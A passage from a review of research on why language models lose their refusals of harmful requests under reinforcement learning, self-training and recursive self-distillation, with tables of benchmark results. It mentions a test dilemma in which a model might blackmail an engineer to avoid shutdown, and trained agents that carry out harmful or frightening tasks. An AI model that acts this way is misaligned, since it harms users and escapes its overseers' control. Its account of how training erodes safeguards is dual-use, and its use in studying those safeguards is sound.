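The covariance and the average both use the original policy's probabilities. If success and safety are independent, the covariance is zero and safety doesn't change.

Suppose a model refuses a harmful request 90 percent of the time and no response to it earns a reward. Every path then has the same weight, so the refusal rate stays at 90 percent. Now suppose someone hides the request inside a mathematics problem, so that complying earns a reward of 1 and refusing earns 0. With β equal to 1, the refusal rate falls to:

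0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 × e) ≈ 0.77

Refusals fall further when β is smaller. Cho and colleagues used 0.0001 for their 7B models and 0.001 for their 32B model. At 0.001, the compliant path would have e^1,000 times the weight of the refusal, and refusals would practically vanish.

Cho and colleagues also derive a limit that doesn't assume independence. The probability of a safe response can change by at most the square root of the χ² divergence, another measure of the distance between two policies. With such small values of β, this limit is often too loose to help. If the original model solves a problem half the time and the best policy always solves it, the χ² divergence is 1. The limit is then also 1, and a probability can never change by more than that.

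A more important gap is that the theory optimizes the policy for each prompt separately, whereas a real model uses the same weights for every prompt. The theory explains why a mathematics reward need not directly favor compliance, but it doesn't rule out that training on mathematics could affect refusals through those shared weights.

Cho and colleagues tested six models trained with RLVR on mathematics or code, three of which they had trained themselves. They compared each model with the one it started from, so they could detect side effects of the training. They did the same for two models that had learned mathematics through SFT on fixed sets of worked solutions.

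The safety tests contained 1,418 harmful prompts, 1,000 of them from the BeaverTails collection. The rest covered hate speech, controversial topics, physical safety and other harmful questions. A classifier from HarmBench, a widely used safety benchmark, labeled each reply as harmful or not.

On average, the share of harmful replies fell by 3.2 percentage points after RLVR and rose by 24.8 points after SFT. The results for individual models are less reassuring. In the table below, the rates of harmful replies are averages across the five prompt sets, weighted by size. MATH500 is a set of 500 competition mathematics problems. All figures are percentages.

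| Trained model | Method | Starting model | Harmful replies | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleRL-Zoo 7B | RLVR | Qwen2.5-7B, pretrained | 26.0 → 28.6 | 64.6 → 78.2 |
| SimpleRL-Zoo Math 7B | RLVR | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 59.8 → 51.0 | 63.6 → 80.2 |
| Cho and colleagues' 7B model with REINFORCE++ | RLVR | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 59.8 → 39.4 | 63.6 → 57.8 |
| CodeR1 7B | RLVR | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 14.5 → 15.2 | not given |
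| Cho and colleagues' 7B model with GRPO | RLVR | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 14.5 → 16.9 | 77.2 → 76.2 |
| Cho and colleagues' 32B model with GRPO | RLVR | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 9.8 → 13.8 | 81.6 → 82.2 |
| OpenThinker 32B | SFT | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 9.8 → 25.0 | 81.6 → 93.2 |
| s1.1 32B | SFT | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 9.8 → 44.1 | 81.6 → 91.6 |

The average improvement in safety after RLVR comes entirely from the two models that started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. That model gave harmful replies to about 60 percent of the prompts, so it had few refusals to lose. The other four models became slightly less safe.

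The three chat models are the best test of whether refusals survive, because they have had safety training. Their rates of harmful replies rose by 0.6 to 4.0 points. For the 32B model, the rate on the BeaverTails prompts rose from 9.9 to 15.7 percent. That increase is nearly four standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The 32B model's results on the smaller sets hardly changed.

The largest apparent improvement may have come from harmful answers becoming less complete, rather than from more refusals. After training with REINFORCE++, a relative of the REINFORCE algorithm, the model gave far fewer replies that the HarmBench classifier labeled harmful. But on a second judge's harmfulness scale of 0 to 4, its average score fell only from 2.90 to 2.76 on the BeaverTails prompts, and rose from 2.14 to 2.30 on the hate speech prompts. The two judges may disagree because the HarmBench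 classifier doesn't count vague or very short answers as harmful.

RLVR still did much less damage to the chat models than SFT, but the comparison doesn't control for how much the models learned. Cho and colleagues' two chat models stayed within about a point of their original MATH500 scores. On the 2024 AIME, a harder competition with 30 problems, the 7B model solved two more problems and the 32B model one more. The SFT models improved from 13 percent to 53 and 60 percent on the same competition. Cho and colleagues also stopped their own runs early. Their models may have kept their refusals partly because training changed them little.

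*Bait* (2026) reports that on-policy reinforcement learning, which trains a model on its own fresh samples, can still remove the model's safety behavior while preserving its capabilities if an attacker uses a reward that favors harm.

Training with a harmless reward can also weaken safety in ways that ordinary refusal tests miss. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning* (2025) studied chat models trained with reinforcement learning to use a search engine. The models still mostly refused harmful requests. But when a small change to the set-up prompted them to search, they made a series of harmful searches, and their safety scores fell below those of the original models. GRPO caused a larger decline than PPO, an older reinforcement learning algorithm.

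### Models that set their own tasks

In some methods, a model generates both the exercises and the answers it trains on. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) tested six models trained this way, and all six were less safe overall after training.

Four of them came from a method called Absolute-Zero, in which one model alternates between writing coding tasks and solving them. It earns a reward for writing tasks that are useful to learn from and for solving tasks correctly. A program checks both the tasks and the answers by running the code. The model therefore trains on text it has newly generated, using a reward instead of a fixed set of filtered answers.

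Shao and colleagues compared each Absolute-Zero model with the Qwen2.5 model it started from. Two of the starting models were general pretrained models and two were coding models. The first three tests measure the percentage of safe replies. RedCode-Gen, which contains 160 requests for malicious code, measures the percentage of refusals, and they ran it only on the coding models.

| Starting model | HarmBench | HEx-PHI | SALAD-Bench | RedCode-Gen |
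|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 64.0 → 59.5 | 59.0 → 56.3 | 75.4 → 69.2 | not tested |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 64.8 → 57.0 | 70.3 → 58.7 | 78.2 → 70.8 | not tested |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 70.5 → 63.5 | 70.0 → 59.3 | 82.1 → 72.7 | 31.3 → 0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 66.5 → 60.8 | 55.3 → 45.0 | 73.4 → 67.7 | 32.5 → 5.0 |

Safety fell in all 14 comparisons. Some of the smaller changes could be chance, since HarmBench has only 400 requests and HEx-PHI has 300. On SALAD-Bench, which has more than 21,000 requests, safety fell by about 6 to 9 points. When Shao and colleagues repeated the training of the two 7B models and tested them every ten steps, safety declined gradually over 200 steps.

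Refusals fell most on requests for malicious code. The 7B coding model refused 50 of the 160 requests before training and only one afterward. The judge counts a reply as a refusal only if the model clearly declines, so irrelevant or broken code also lowers the refusal rate. The drop therefore doesn't mean that the model wrote 49 more working pieces of malware.

SEAgent, the fifth model, learned to operate a computer by training on text from its own recent attempts at tasks, which another component chose to match its current ability. Shao and colleagues compared it with UI-TARS-7B-DPO, the model it started from, on 140 risky computer tasks. UI-TARS-7B-DPO completed an unsafe action in 39.5 percent of them, and SEAgent did so in 55.3 percent. The rate rose from 18.2 to 71.4 percent on tasks with phishing websites but fell from 44.4 to 12.5 percent on CAPTCHA tasks.

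An agent that becomes better at using a computer will complete more harmful tasks, even if it is no more willing to attempt them. But Shao and colleagues also had a judge assess what the agent intended to do, and unsafe intentions became more common in most categories after training. One instruction was to insert a horrifying picture into an ordinary video to frighten viewers. The original agent refused, but the trained agent began to carry it out.

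The sixth model came from AgentGen, which generates environments and planning tasks, then trains an agent on recorded solutions. This data is closer to ordinary SFT data than to fresh samples. The model started from Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, and its safety score also fell on a test of 2,000 agent tasks.

These comparisons show that each model changed, but not that self-training does more harm than other ways to teach the same skill, because none of them includes a model that learned as much from other data. The Absolute-Zero models also did not start as chat models, so they show little about how well a chat model's safety training lasts. *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* gives some evidence on that, since it tracked three chat models, which also refused less after self-training.

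Shao and colleagues tried to repair one Absolute-Zero model with a short round of safety training. Its share of safe replies on HarmBench rose from 59.5 to 62.8 percent, still below the original 64.0.

Shao and colleagues also found a large loss of refusals without training. Qwen3-Coder-480B worked on software problems and recorded useful strategies. When they added those strategies to its context, its refusal rate on RedCode-Gen fell from 99.4 to 54.4 percent. Telling the model to treat the strategies only as references raised the rate to 66.9 percent.

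This result matters for self-distillation because context that helps a teacher solve problems could also make it refuse less often, and the student could learn to refuse less often too.

### Does safety training last through later reinforcement learning?

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic trained Claude models on documents about the company's principles for Claude, stories about AIs that behave well, and better examples of good conduct. They reported that the resulting improvements did not fade during later reinforcement learning, and that the models' behavior continued to improve.

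This is evidence that reinforcement learning doesn't have to erase earlier safety training. But the main measure was how often the models took harmful actions in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown, rather than how often they refused harmful requests. Anthropic's reinforcement learning also includes tasks that reward harmless behavior, so the result doesn't show what would happen if the later training rewarded only mathematics or code.

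Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI tested the effect of adding a small amount of such data in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*. They replaced 5 percent of a standard reinforcement learning mixture with conversations that rewarded traits such as honesty, fairness and caution. They then compared the resulting model with one trained on the standard mixture alone, using the same amount of computation.

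The model with the added data did better on 44 of 53 evaluations of safety, honesty and related behavior. The average improvement was 9.1 percentage points, though the model did significantly worse on three evaluations. Jagadeesh and colleagues then fine-tuned both models to give inaccurate or unsafe medical answers. The model with the added data again behaved better and lost less of its good behavior.

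In this experiment, the safety data and the skill data were part of the same training run. The experiment shows that a small share of safety data can improve the outcome of reinforcement learning, but not that earlier safety training would last through a later run without safety data.

### Why the results differ

The results for RLVR and Absolute-Zero conflict less than the two studies' conclusions do. Both studies include a model that started from the pretrained Qwen2.5-7B and learned through rewards from a program. The rate of harmful replies rose by 2.6 points for the model in Cho and colleagues' tests and by 4.5 points for the one in Shao and colleagues' HarmBench test. The prompts differ, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but both point to a modest loss of safety. Cho and colleagues reached a more favorable conclusion largely because they averaged this model's results with those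 of models that had started out much less safe.

Safety tests also seem to reveal a larger loss of refusals when they resemble the new skill. The Absolute-Zero coding models practiced writing code, and their refusals fell most on requests for malicious code. CodeR1 also learned to code, but its harmful replies rose by less than one point on tests made up mostly of other kinds of requests. The search models looked safe until the test prompted them to search. A developer who checks only ordinary chat requests could therefore miss the largest change. Kutasov and colleagues describe a similar problem with Claude 4, whose safety training consisted mostly of chat conversations. That had been enough for models used mainly for chat, but not for agents that use tools.

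Tests with disguised requests may also reveal losses that don't show up with direct ones. After mathematics training with self-rewriting, Llama-2-chat lost nearly twice as many points on requests with a jailbreak as on direct requests. After chemistry training with SDFT, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct lost nearly twice as many points on WildJailbreak as on WildGuardTest. The tests of RLVR and Absolute-Zero relied mainly on direct requests, so they could understate the damage. The larger losses on disguised requests fit the idea that less probable refusals disappear first, but they also fit a simpler explanation, that the same push toward compliance has more effect on a request the model was already close to answering.

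The effect of the amount of training is harder to separate from the effect of the method. RLVR changed the chat models' mathematics scores very little, while the SFT models learned far more and lost far more of their safety. In Joshi and colleagues' experiments, bar exam training needed more aggressive training settings than chemistry or tool use, and both methods then reduced safety more.

How on-policy the data are doesn't by itself predict how well refusals survive. Self-rewriting preserved refusals better than SFT in every comparison, although it uses stale, off-policy text. SDFT uses fresh text from the student, but it preserved refusals less well than SFT after chemistry training. Fresh text is therefore not enough to preserve refusals, but these results don't show that stale text is better, because the two methods were tested with different models, tasks and measures of safety.

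To isolate the effect of fresh samples, researchers would teach copies of one chat model the same skill in several ways, then compare the resulting models at equal gains on the new task. They would report results for direct requests, disguised requests and individual skills separately. Chen and colleagues came close to this design, but their averages combine safety with other abilities.

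## Can a model lose its refusals by training on its own refusals?

A model can lose most of its refusals even when every answer it starts training on is safe. Abdel Sadek and colleagues showed this with two open chat models, Qwen3 14B and Phi-4 14B. They trained each model on its own answers to 20 harmful requests, using recursive self-distillation with a harmless remark as the added context. On a separate test of harmful requests, the models complied with about three in ten at the start and nearly all at the worst point in training, when their scores in mathematics and instruction following had still not fallen. They call this progressive misalignment.

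Ordinary SFT on the same kind of answers did not cause this damage, so the harm came from something in the recursive procedure. The control experiments narrow down the cause.

### How the loop works

The 20 training requests concern weapons, violence, crime, hacking and self-harm, and two of them are simple jailbreaks. Abdel Sadek and colleagues counted all the models' first answers as safe. Qwen3 refused 19 of the 20, usually with "I'm sorry, but I can't assist with that request." Phi-4 more often changed the subject. When asked how to hack into someone's account, for example, it explained how to secure one's own. About half of Phi-4's answers did not explicitly refuse, so Qwen3 is the better example of a model training on its own refusals.

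The added context was one of three fixed remarks: "Excellent", "I like Owls" or "Do not help with my request". The third was a control. Training then repeated these steps:

1. The model answers a harmful request. In the off-policy version it receives the remark first, so the teacher writes the answer. In the on-policy version it answers without the remark, so the student writes it.
2. At each token of that answer, an update moves the model's probabilities without the remark toward its probabilities with it.
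3. The updated model becomes both teacher and student for the next request.

The last step can turn a small effect into a large one. In the earlier logistic example, a refusal probability of 99 percent corresponds to a θ of about 4.6. Suppose that having the remark in the context always lowers θ by 0.5, so that the teacher refuses 98.4 percent of the time. If the teacher is frozen, the student stops changing once it matches that rate. If the student becomes the new teacher each time it catches up, θ falls by another 0.5 in every round:

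| Rounds | Refusals with a frozen teacher | Refusals with a recursive teacher |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| 1 | 98.4% | 98.4% |
| 5 | 98.4% | 89.0% |
| 10 | 98.4% | 40.0% |
| 15 | 98.4% | 5.2% |

In a real model, the effect of the remark could grow, shrink or change direction as the weights change.

### How much compliance rose

Compliance rose most when the teacher wrote the answers. With "Excellent" as the remark, compliance on SORRY-Bench rose from 26 to 94 percent for Phi-4 and from 31 to 97 percent for Qwen3. The remark "I like Owls" raised Phi-4's compliance to 89 percent, even though it has nothing to do with the requests.

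Compliance rose less when the student wrote the answers. It reached 47 to 57 percent with "Excellent", and 73 percent for Qwen3 with "I like Owls". On-policy text therefore didn't prevent the loss of refusals. Whether it reduced the loss is unclear, because the two versions also differed in the direction of the KL divergence and in training settings.

StrongREJECT scores rose too, which suggests that many of the new answers gave real help. Abdel Sadek and colleagues used the original Qwen3 14B as the judge for that test, so one of the models they studied was graded by its earlier version. SORRY-Bench, which uses a separate judge, showed the same pattern.

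These scores come from the most harmful point in each run. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the models throughout training. Models that trained for long enough broke down, for instance by repeating the remark, and the researchers discarded versions that gave nonsensical answers more than 5 percent of the time. From the rest, they chose the version with the highest combined harm score on a held-out fifth of the questions. A developer who stopped at a different point might have a safer model than the one reported. Selecting the most harmful version matters less for a rise of more than 60 points than for the smaller rises.

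Training on fewer harmful requests often still weakened refusals. In one test, 15 of the 20 training requests were harmless, such as "How many days are in a leap year?" With teacher-written answers, compliance reached 90 percent for Phi-4 and 72 percent for Qwen3. With student-written answers, it reached 75 percent for Phi-4 but fell to 14 percent for Qwen3, less than half its starting rate.

Training on more harmful requests did not always produce a larger effect. Phi-4's compliance reached 98 percent after on-policy training on an equal mixture, well above the result for harmful requests alone. Each result comes from a single trained model, and the settings varied between mixtures, so the differences between mixtures are weak evidence.

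### Skills that stayed

The models that had become highly compliant did no worse than the originals on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, or on IFEval, so a developer who ran only these two tests would not have noticed the change. The SDFT experiments by Joshi and colleagues separate refusals from skills less clearly, because the models in them also got worse at following instructions.

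Two benchmarks aren't enough to show that a model has kept its general abilities. GSM8K is fairly easy for models of this size, and neither test covers coding, factual knowledge or long conversations.

The training also wasn't meant to teach the models anything useful. Abdel Sadek and colleagues leave open whether refusals would erode the same way if a developer used recursive self-distillation to improve a skill such as coding.

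### Users who praise refusals

A fixed remark is artificial feedback, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tried simulated users. They adapted a method from *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) that uses a user's next message as the added context. For example, if a user complains that an email is too informal, the model learns to write what it would have written if it had known about the complaint.

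A smaller model, Qwen3 8B, played two users, an enthusiastic learner and one who valued practical usefulness. In the on-policy version, the user commented after each answer, with instructions to be positive, accept refusals and ask for nothing more. After an early refusal, the enthusiastic user replied, "I appreciate the clear and firm response." Even so, Qwen3 14B's compliance on SORRY-Bench rose from 31 percent to as much as 55 percent.

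These users had to respond positively to everything, so they also praised harmful answers once the model began to give them. That praise may have sped up the later part of the decline, but it can't explain how the decline began, since the first answers were all safe.

In the off-policy version, the user instead stated a preference before the model answered, and compliance rose to as much as 64 percent. The users had instructions to welcome refusals here too, but they also asked for clear, accessible or useful explanations, and a flat refusal explains very little. These requests may have pushed the model slightly toward answering, which makes the on-policy result more surprising.

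The owl result is harder to reconcile with what Kleine Buening and colleagues found. They examined how follow-up messages changed the probabilities that Qwen3-8B assigned to its earlier answers. Relevant complaints changed these probabilities strongly, while unrelated messages had almost no effect. In one example, a user asked for an email to a teammate and then asked for 27 × 4. The second request barely changed the probabilities for the email.

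A remark about owls should therefore teach a model almost nothing in a single update. Its large effect may come from repetition, since the same remark at every step could keep pushing the model in one direction. Real users change the subject in many ways, so the small effects of those changes may cancel out. Kleine Buening and colleagues also looked at ordinary exchanges, and a remark might affect a refusal differently.

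They trained Qwen3-8B on about 14,000 real conversations, which improved its instruction following and general helpfulness. They didn't report whether the model kept its refusals, but they warned that users' follow-up messages could encourage a model to break its safety rules.

### What the controls rule out

Abdel Sadek and colleagues ran several controls, each of which changed part of the procedure:

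| Training | Added remark | Does the teacher change? | Compliance with harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on the first safe answers | None during training | No teacher | Fell slightly |
| Self-distillation from a frozen teacher | "Excellent" | No | Did not rise |
| Recursive self-distillation | "Excellent" or "I like Owls" | Yes | Rose sharply |
| Recursive self-distillation | "Do not help with my request" | Yes | Fell or stayed about the same |
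| Recursive self-distillation on random benign prompts | A harmless remark | Yes | Did not rise in early tests |

The SFT control used the 20 answers that the initial teacher had written. Compliance fell slightly, but it should have risen if training on a model's own text, or on harmful requests, were enough to remove refusals. The f − p rule predicts this fall because f is 1 when every training answer is a refusal, so training makes refusals more likely.

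The frozen-teacher control, which added the remark but kept the original model as the teacher, showed that the remark and the distillation loss were not enough to do the damage without the recursion. But this control fixed both the teacher's weights and the 20 answers the student trained on, whereas the recursive version changed the weights and wrote new answers. A frozen teacher that kept writing new answers would show whether the changing weights or the changing text did the damage. Abdel Sadek and colleagues ran their control only with teacher-written answers, so it is weaker evidence about the on-policy version.

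The control that used "Do not help with my request" as the added context shows that the recursion removes refusals only with some contexts. It is a strong control because the researchers again reported the most harmful version of the model from each run. Even that version was about as safe as the original, or safer.

The evidence on benign prompts is weaker. Abdel Sadek and colleagues give no figures for their early tests with random prompts. Off-policy training on the selected benign prompts described earlier raised compliance on SORRY-Bench to 83 percent for Qwen3 and 70 percent for Phi-4. When the researchers trained on the benign prompts they predicted would do the least harm, Qwen3's compliance fell slightly, but Phi-4's rose from 26 percent to 55 percent with off-policy training and 47 percent with on-policy training. An arbitrary set of benign prompts may therefore weaken Phi-4's refusals.

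The controls show that training on its own samples isn't enough to make a model lose its refusals. The loss appeared when the model trained recursively with certain kinds of added context. Nearly all of Qwen3's first answers were refusals, and it still lost them, which is evidence against the idea that refusals fade because they are rare in the training data.

### Repeated self-training without a remark

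The controls omit one combination, recursion with no added context. In self-distillation, the teacher and student would then be the same model with the same input, so their predictions would be identical, the KL divergence would be zero and the weights wouldn't change.

The nearest equivalent to training a model on its own refusals is to fine-tune it repeatedly on its own ordinary outputs. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, tested whether this strengthens traits a model already has. They first trained each model to show one of seven traits, including sycophancy, superstitious optimism and giving harmful advice. Each model then answered everyday questions, and they trained the next model on its answers.

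Under SFT, the traits mostly stayed the same or faded. Growth was rare and depended on small details. In one set-up, superstitious optimism grew when the researchers taught it with 24 examples, but when they used 26, it had almost vanished by the sixth round. In a related experiment where models wrote documents instead of chat replies, traits grew in 12 of 270 runs. When a trait did grow under SFT, the text usually became less coherent, and the most superstitious model ended up writing mostly emojis.

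Roe and colleagues got a different result with DPO, training models to prefer the latest model's answers over the original model's. Traits often grew when each round continued from the previous round's weights, but mostly didn't when each round restarted from the original model. When training continued from the previous weights, as in recursive self-distillation, each round changed the model in the same direction and the changes accumulated.

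These experiments only partly test for progressive misalignment. Roe and colleagues didn't measure refusals, and they restarted each SFT round from the original weights, which would limit any build-up from one round to the next.

*Phantom Gains* measured refusals after self-training without added context. In one method, the model answered each question several times and trained on the majority answer. The safety test used four answers to each of 50 harmful requests. Three runs of this test on the same saved models gave changes in the refusal rate of −1.5, −11.5 and −0.5 percentage points. Only the 11.5-point drop was statistically significant, and it didn't repeat.

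The paper concludes only that any change was smaller than about 11 points. A loss within that limit could be as large as those after some other kinds of self-training, but it would be smaller than the one Abdel Sadek and colleagues found. The paper also shows that a small test can easily mislead, since a version with ten requests appeared to show a 10-point loss of refusals.

### Teachers that change at every step

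Other researchers have found that self-distillation is unstable when the teacher is always the latest version of the student. They measured skills, not refusals, but their results support the idea that recursion can amplify small changes.

*Self-Distilled RLVR* (2026) gives a mathematical reason. Let L be the average KL divergence between the teacher's predictions and the student's. When the student updates and then becomes the teacher, the change in L has two parts:

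change in L = Δ(student) + Δ(teacher)

The first part is zero or negative, because the student moves toward the current teacher. The second part comes from the change in the teacher, and nothing in the training controls its sign. If the student's progress reduces L by 0.02 but the teacher's change adds 0.03, L rises by 0.01 even though the student moved toward its teacher. The theorem shows that a correct step at each stage doesn't guarantee a good result overall, but it doesn't predict that the model will drift toward compliance.

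Shenfeld and colleagues found that using the latest student as the teacher in SDFT amplified small random changes until training diverged. With a frozen teacher, training was stable but the student learned less. SDFT's running-average teacher is a compromise between the two.

Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026) saw a similar result in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* with SDPO, which gives the teacher feedback such as error messages from a failed program. When the latest student was the teacher, training eventually diverged, and the best accuracy on competitive programming problems was 36.1 percent, compared with 48.8 percent for a frozen teacher and 49.3 percent for a running-average teacher.

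How often the teacher changes has a large effect. In *When Should the Teacher Move?*, Guo, Bi and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on chemistry questions with different update schedules. When the teacher changed at every step, answers grew to nearly 17,000 tokens by step 14 and the researchers had to stop the run. After 100 steps, accuracy was 22.5 percent with a teacher that changed every two steps, 69.7 percent with a frozen teacher, and 75.5 percent with one that changed every 50 steps. But in a longer run, accuracy under the 50-step schedule fell to zero at step 189. Guo and colleagues attribute this to copying the student into the teacher when the student had drifted.

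A slowly changing teacher can also amplify a particular habit. *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (2026) studied models that learned to express less uncertainty while reasoning. Their answers became shorter and their performance dropped more with a running-average teacher than with a frozen one. The paper's explanation is that a more confident student becomes a more confident teacher, which makes the next student more confident still. Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose a similar mechanism for compliance.

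In progressive misalignment, unlike in these failures, the models lost their refusals before their answers broke down, so a developer watching for collapse could miss the change.

*One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026) reviews the usual ways to keep a self-teacher stable, such as freezing it, averaging its weights over time and updating it only occasionally. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested a frozen teacher and one that changed after every update, but nothing in between. Their results therefore don't show how much a running-average teacher, like the one in SDFT, would weaken refusals.

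### Larger models lost more

Abdel Sadek and colleagues repeated the off-policy experiment with "Excellent" on six Qwen3 models, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. They report that the harm increased with model size. The smallest model became slightly safer, while the 32B model's scores rose by 64 points on SORRY-Bench and 65 on StrongREJECT.

They suggest that larger models respond more strongly to their context, so self-distillation can change them more. Hübotter and colleagues found a similar pattern for useful training. SDPO beat GRPO by a large margin on bigger Qwen3 models and a small one on smaller models, and it did worse than GRPO on a 1.5B Qwen2.5 model.

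Part of the trend may come from how the tests work. Smaller models complied more often to begin with, so they had fewer refusals to lose. The 14B model's compliance rose by about 66 points to 97 percent, so a larger model's compliance could not end up much higher. StrongREJECT also gives higher scores to specific and convincing answers, so a more capable model can score higher even if it refuses just as often.

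The scaling test covered one model family, one remark and only off-policy training. Across all their experiments, Abdel Sadek and colleagues studied two model families and no model with more than 32 billion parameters, so the trend may not continue in the much larger models that leading companies use.

### Changes in the first few tokens

Abdel Sadek and colleagues measured the KL divergence between the original Qwen3 14B and later versions at each token position, averaged over answers to SORRY-Bench requests. The divergence grew as training continued, and most of it was in the first few tokens. This fits the theory that safety training is shallow, meaning it mainly affects how an answer begins.

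They hypothesize that the remark slightly changes the probabilities of those first tokens, and that recursion amplifies the change. If an answer begins with an offer of help instead of "I'm sorry", the rest of the answer is likely to comply with the request.

The measurements don't establish that this is the cause. A model's opening words usually determine whether it refuses or complies, so almost any process that replaced refusals with compliance would produce a large divergence in those words.

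The hypothesis also has to explain why training made the models more compliant. Before training, adding "Excellent" or "I like Owls" to a harmful request left the models' compliance about the same or lowered it. In the logistic example, the loop would strengthen refusals if the remark initially made them more likely. So if training simply amplified a remark's initial effect, any remark that lowered compliance at first would have lowered it further, but compliance rose instead.

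The average compliance rate may not reveal small changes in token probabilities that matter later, or the remark's effect may reverse as the model changes. Researchers could check this by measuring compliance with and without the remark at every stage of training. If the hypothesis is right, the remark should start making the current model more compliant before its refusals begin to disappear.

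## Why might refusals go while skills stay?

Researchers have several explanations for how training could remove a model's refusals without harming its skills. Most apply to fine-tuning in general, not only to training on a model's own samples, and more than one may be right. They matter most for plainly harmful requests, where refusal is usually the most likely response, so the low-probability hypothesis doesn't apply.

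### A few opening words decide the answer

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of an answer. A model usually goes on to refuse after beginning with "I cannot" and to help after beginning with "Sure". Safety training can therefore succeed by making refusal openings likely, without making harmful text less likely after any other opening.

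Suppose that a model opens with a refusal 99 percent of the time. After such an opening it completes the refusal 99 percent of the time, but after a helpful opening it refuses only 10 percent of the time. Its overall refusal rate is about 98 percent. If training cuts refusal openings to 50 percent and changes nothing else, the overall rate falls to about 55 percent:

0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.10 ≈ 0.55

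A model that recovered from helpful openings 90 percent of the time would still refuse about 94 percent of requests after the same change. A math solution depends less on its opening, since many first sentences can lead to the right answer.

Qi and colleagues showed how much the opening of a model's answer matters by writing it themselves. The pretrained Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 68.6 percent of the requests in the HEx-PHI benchmark. When they started its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate fell to 2.1 percent. When they started the chat version's answers with five tokens of a harmful answer, it produced harmful content 42 percent of the time.

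Benign training data can change these openings quickly. Chat models often start with a phrase such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", while the answers in many data sets start directly with the content. The model gives those direct openings a low probability, so the first updates are large. When Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on summaries of dialogues, its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5 to 22.1 percent in the first ten updates, but had reached only 25.5 percent after more than 600.

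To test whether the opening tokens were responsible, they added a constraint that strongly discouraged changes to the first five tokens and only weakly discouraged later ones. They also tried a warm-up, which raises the learning rate gradually over the first ten updates. The table gives the percentage of harmful answers after training, starting from 1.5:

| Training data | SFT | SFT with warm-up | Constrained SFT | Constrained SFT with warm-up |
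|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples | 88.9 | 89.4 | 29.1 | 4.6 |
| Dialogue summaries | 23.4 | 3.8 | 23.1 | 3.2 |
| Database queries | 15.4 | 3.3 | 2.0 | 3.2 |
| Mathematics (GSM8K) | 3.3 | 2.9 | 3.1 | 2.0 |

The results for harmful examples support the explanation well. With warm-up, a weak constraint on every token left the rate at 86.2 percent, so the improvement came from protecting the first five tokens. But on benign data, warm-up alone prevented most of the damage. That damage may still occur in the openings, but it seems to depend on large early updates and is easy to avoid. This fits Joshi and colleagues' finding that gentler settings greatly reduce forgetting.

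Qi and colleagues also trained the chat model on answers that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals. When they then trained it on the dialogue summaries, its harmful rate was only 2.1 percent, even without warm-up. This suggests that deeper safety training lasts better, but the extra data also included ordinary refusals, which could have helped.

Safety training can affect more than the opening words of an answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports a training method that suppressed unsafe text 2.7 times as strongly as standard DPO between the 20th and 100th tokens. If models trained this way lost their refusals as easily as other models, then safety training's focus on the opening words would be a poor explanation for the loss.

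Training a model on its own samples should do less of this damage, because the samples begin the way the model's answers usually begin. That may be why Llama-2-chat kept more of its refusals when Yang and colleagues had it rewrite the training answers. But this reasoning can't explain what happened in recursive self-distillation, where the model's first few tokens changed most even though it had written the training text.

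### Training that never calls for a refusal

Training on ordinary tasks rewards answering. If the model learns to answer whatever it receives, it may also answer harmful requests. Its skills would suffer less, because skill tests also require answering harmless questions.

In 2023, a team led by Xiangyu Qi reported that fine-tuning on benign data could weaken refusals. They suggested that the model may forget its safety training, or that learning to be more helpful may conflict with being harmless.

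Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, have since compared different kinds of benign data. They used LoRA to fine-tune seven chat models with 8 to 32 billion parameters on each of five data sets. They did this three times per data set, with 1,600 examples in every run. They counted refusals as weakened if compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points.

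| Training data | Runs that weakened refusals | Median change in compliance |
|---|---|---|
| General instructions (Alpaca) | 21 of 21 | +22 points |
| General instructions (Dolly) | 18 of 21 | +22 points |
| Coding instructions (Code-Alpaca) | 15 of 21 | +15 points |
| Mathematics problems (GSM8K) | 3 of 21 | Slightly below 0 |
| Medical exam questions (MedQA) | 0 of 21 | Slightly below 0 |

Before training, for example, Llama-3.1-8B refused to explain how to rob a bank. It still refused after training on the mathematics problems, but after 200 updates on Alpaca, it began to plan the robbery.

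The form of the prompts may matter more than the lack of refusals in the training data, which can't by itself explain this pattern because mathematics problems and medical exams don't call for refusals either. Alpaca consists of open requests to write, list or explain something, and many harmful requests have the same form. A model that learns to answer such requests immediately may be more likely to answer harmful ones too than a model that learns to solve word problems.

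The wording of the answers matters too. Yang and colleagues trained Llama-2-chat on the same Alpaca prompts with either the original answers or the model's own rewrites of them, and it lost far fewer refusals with the rewrites.

The type of data also doesn't reliably predict refusal loss for every model. All three mathematics runs that weakened refusals used OLMo-2-13B, whose compliance rose by 23 to 35 points. Llama-2-chat also lost many refusals after mathematics training in Yang and colleagues' work. Still, the results suggest that the subject may have protected refusals as much as fresh samples did when Cho and colleagues found small losses after reinforcement learning on mathematics.

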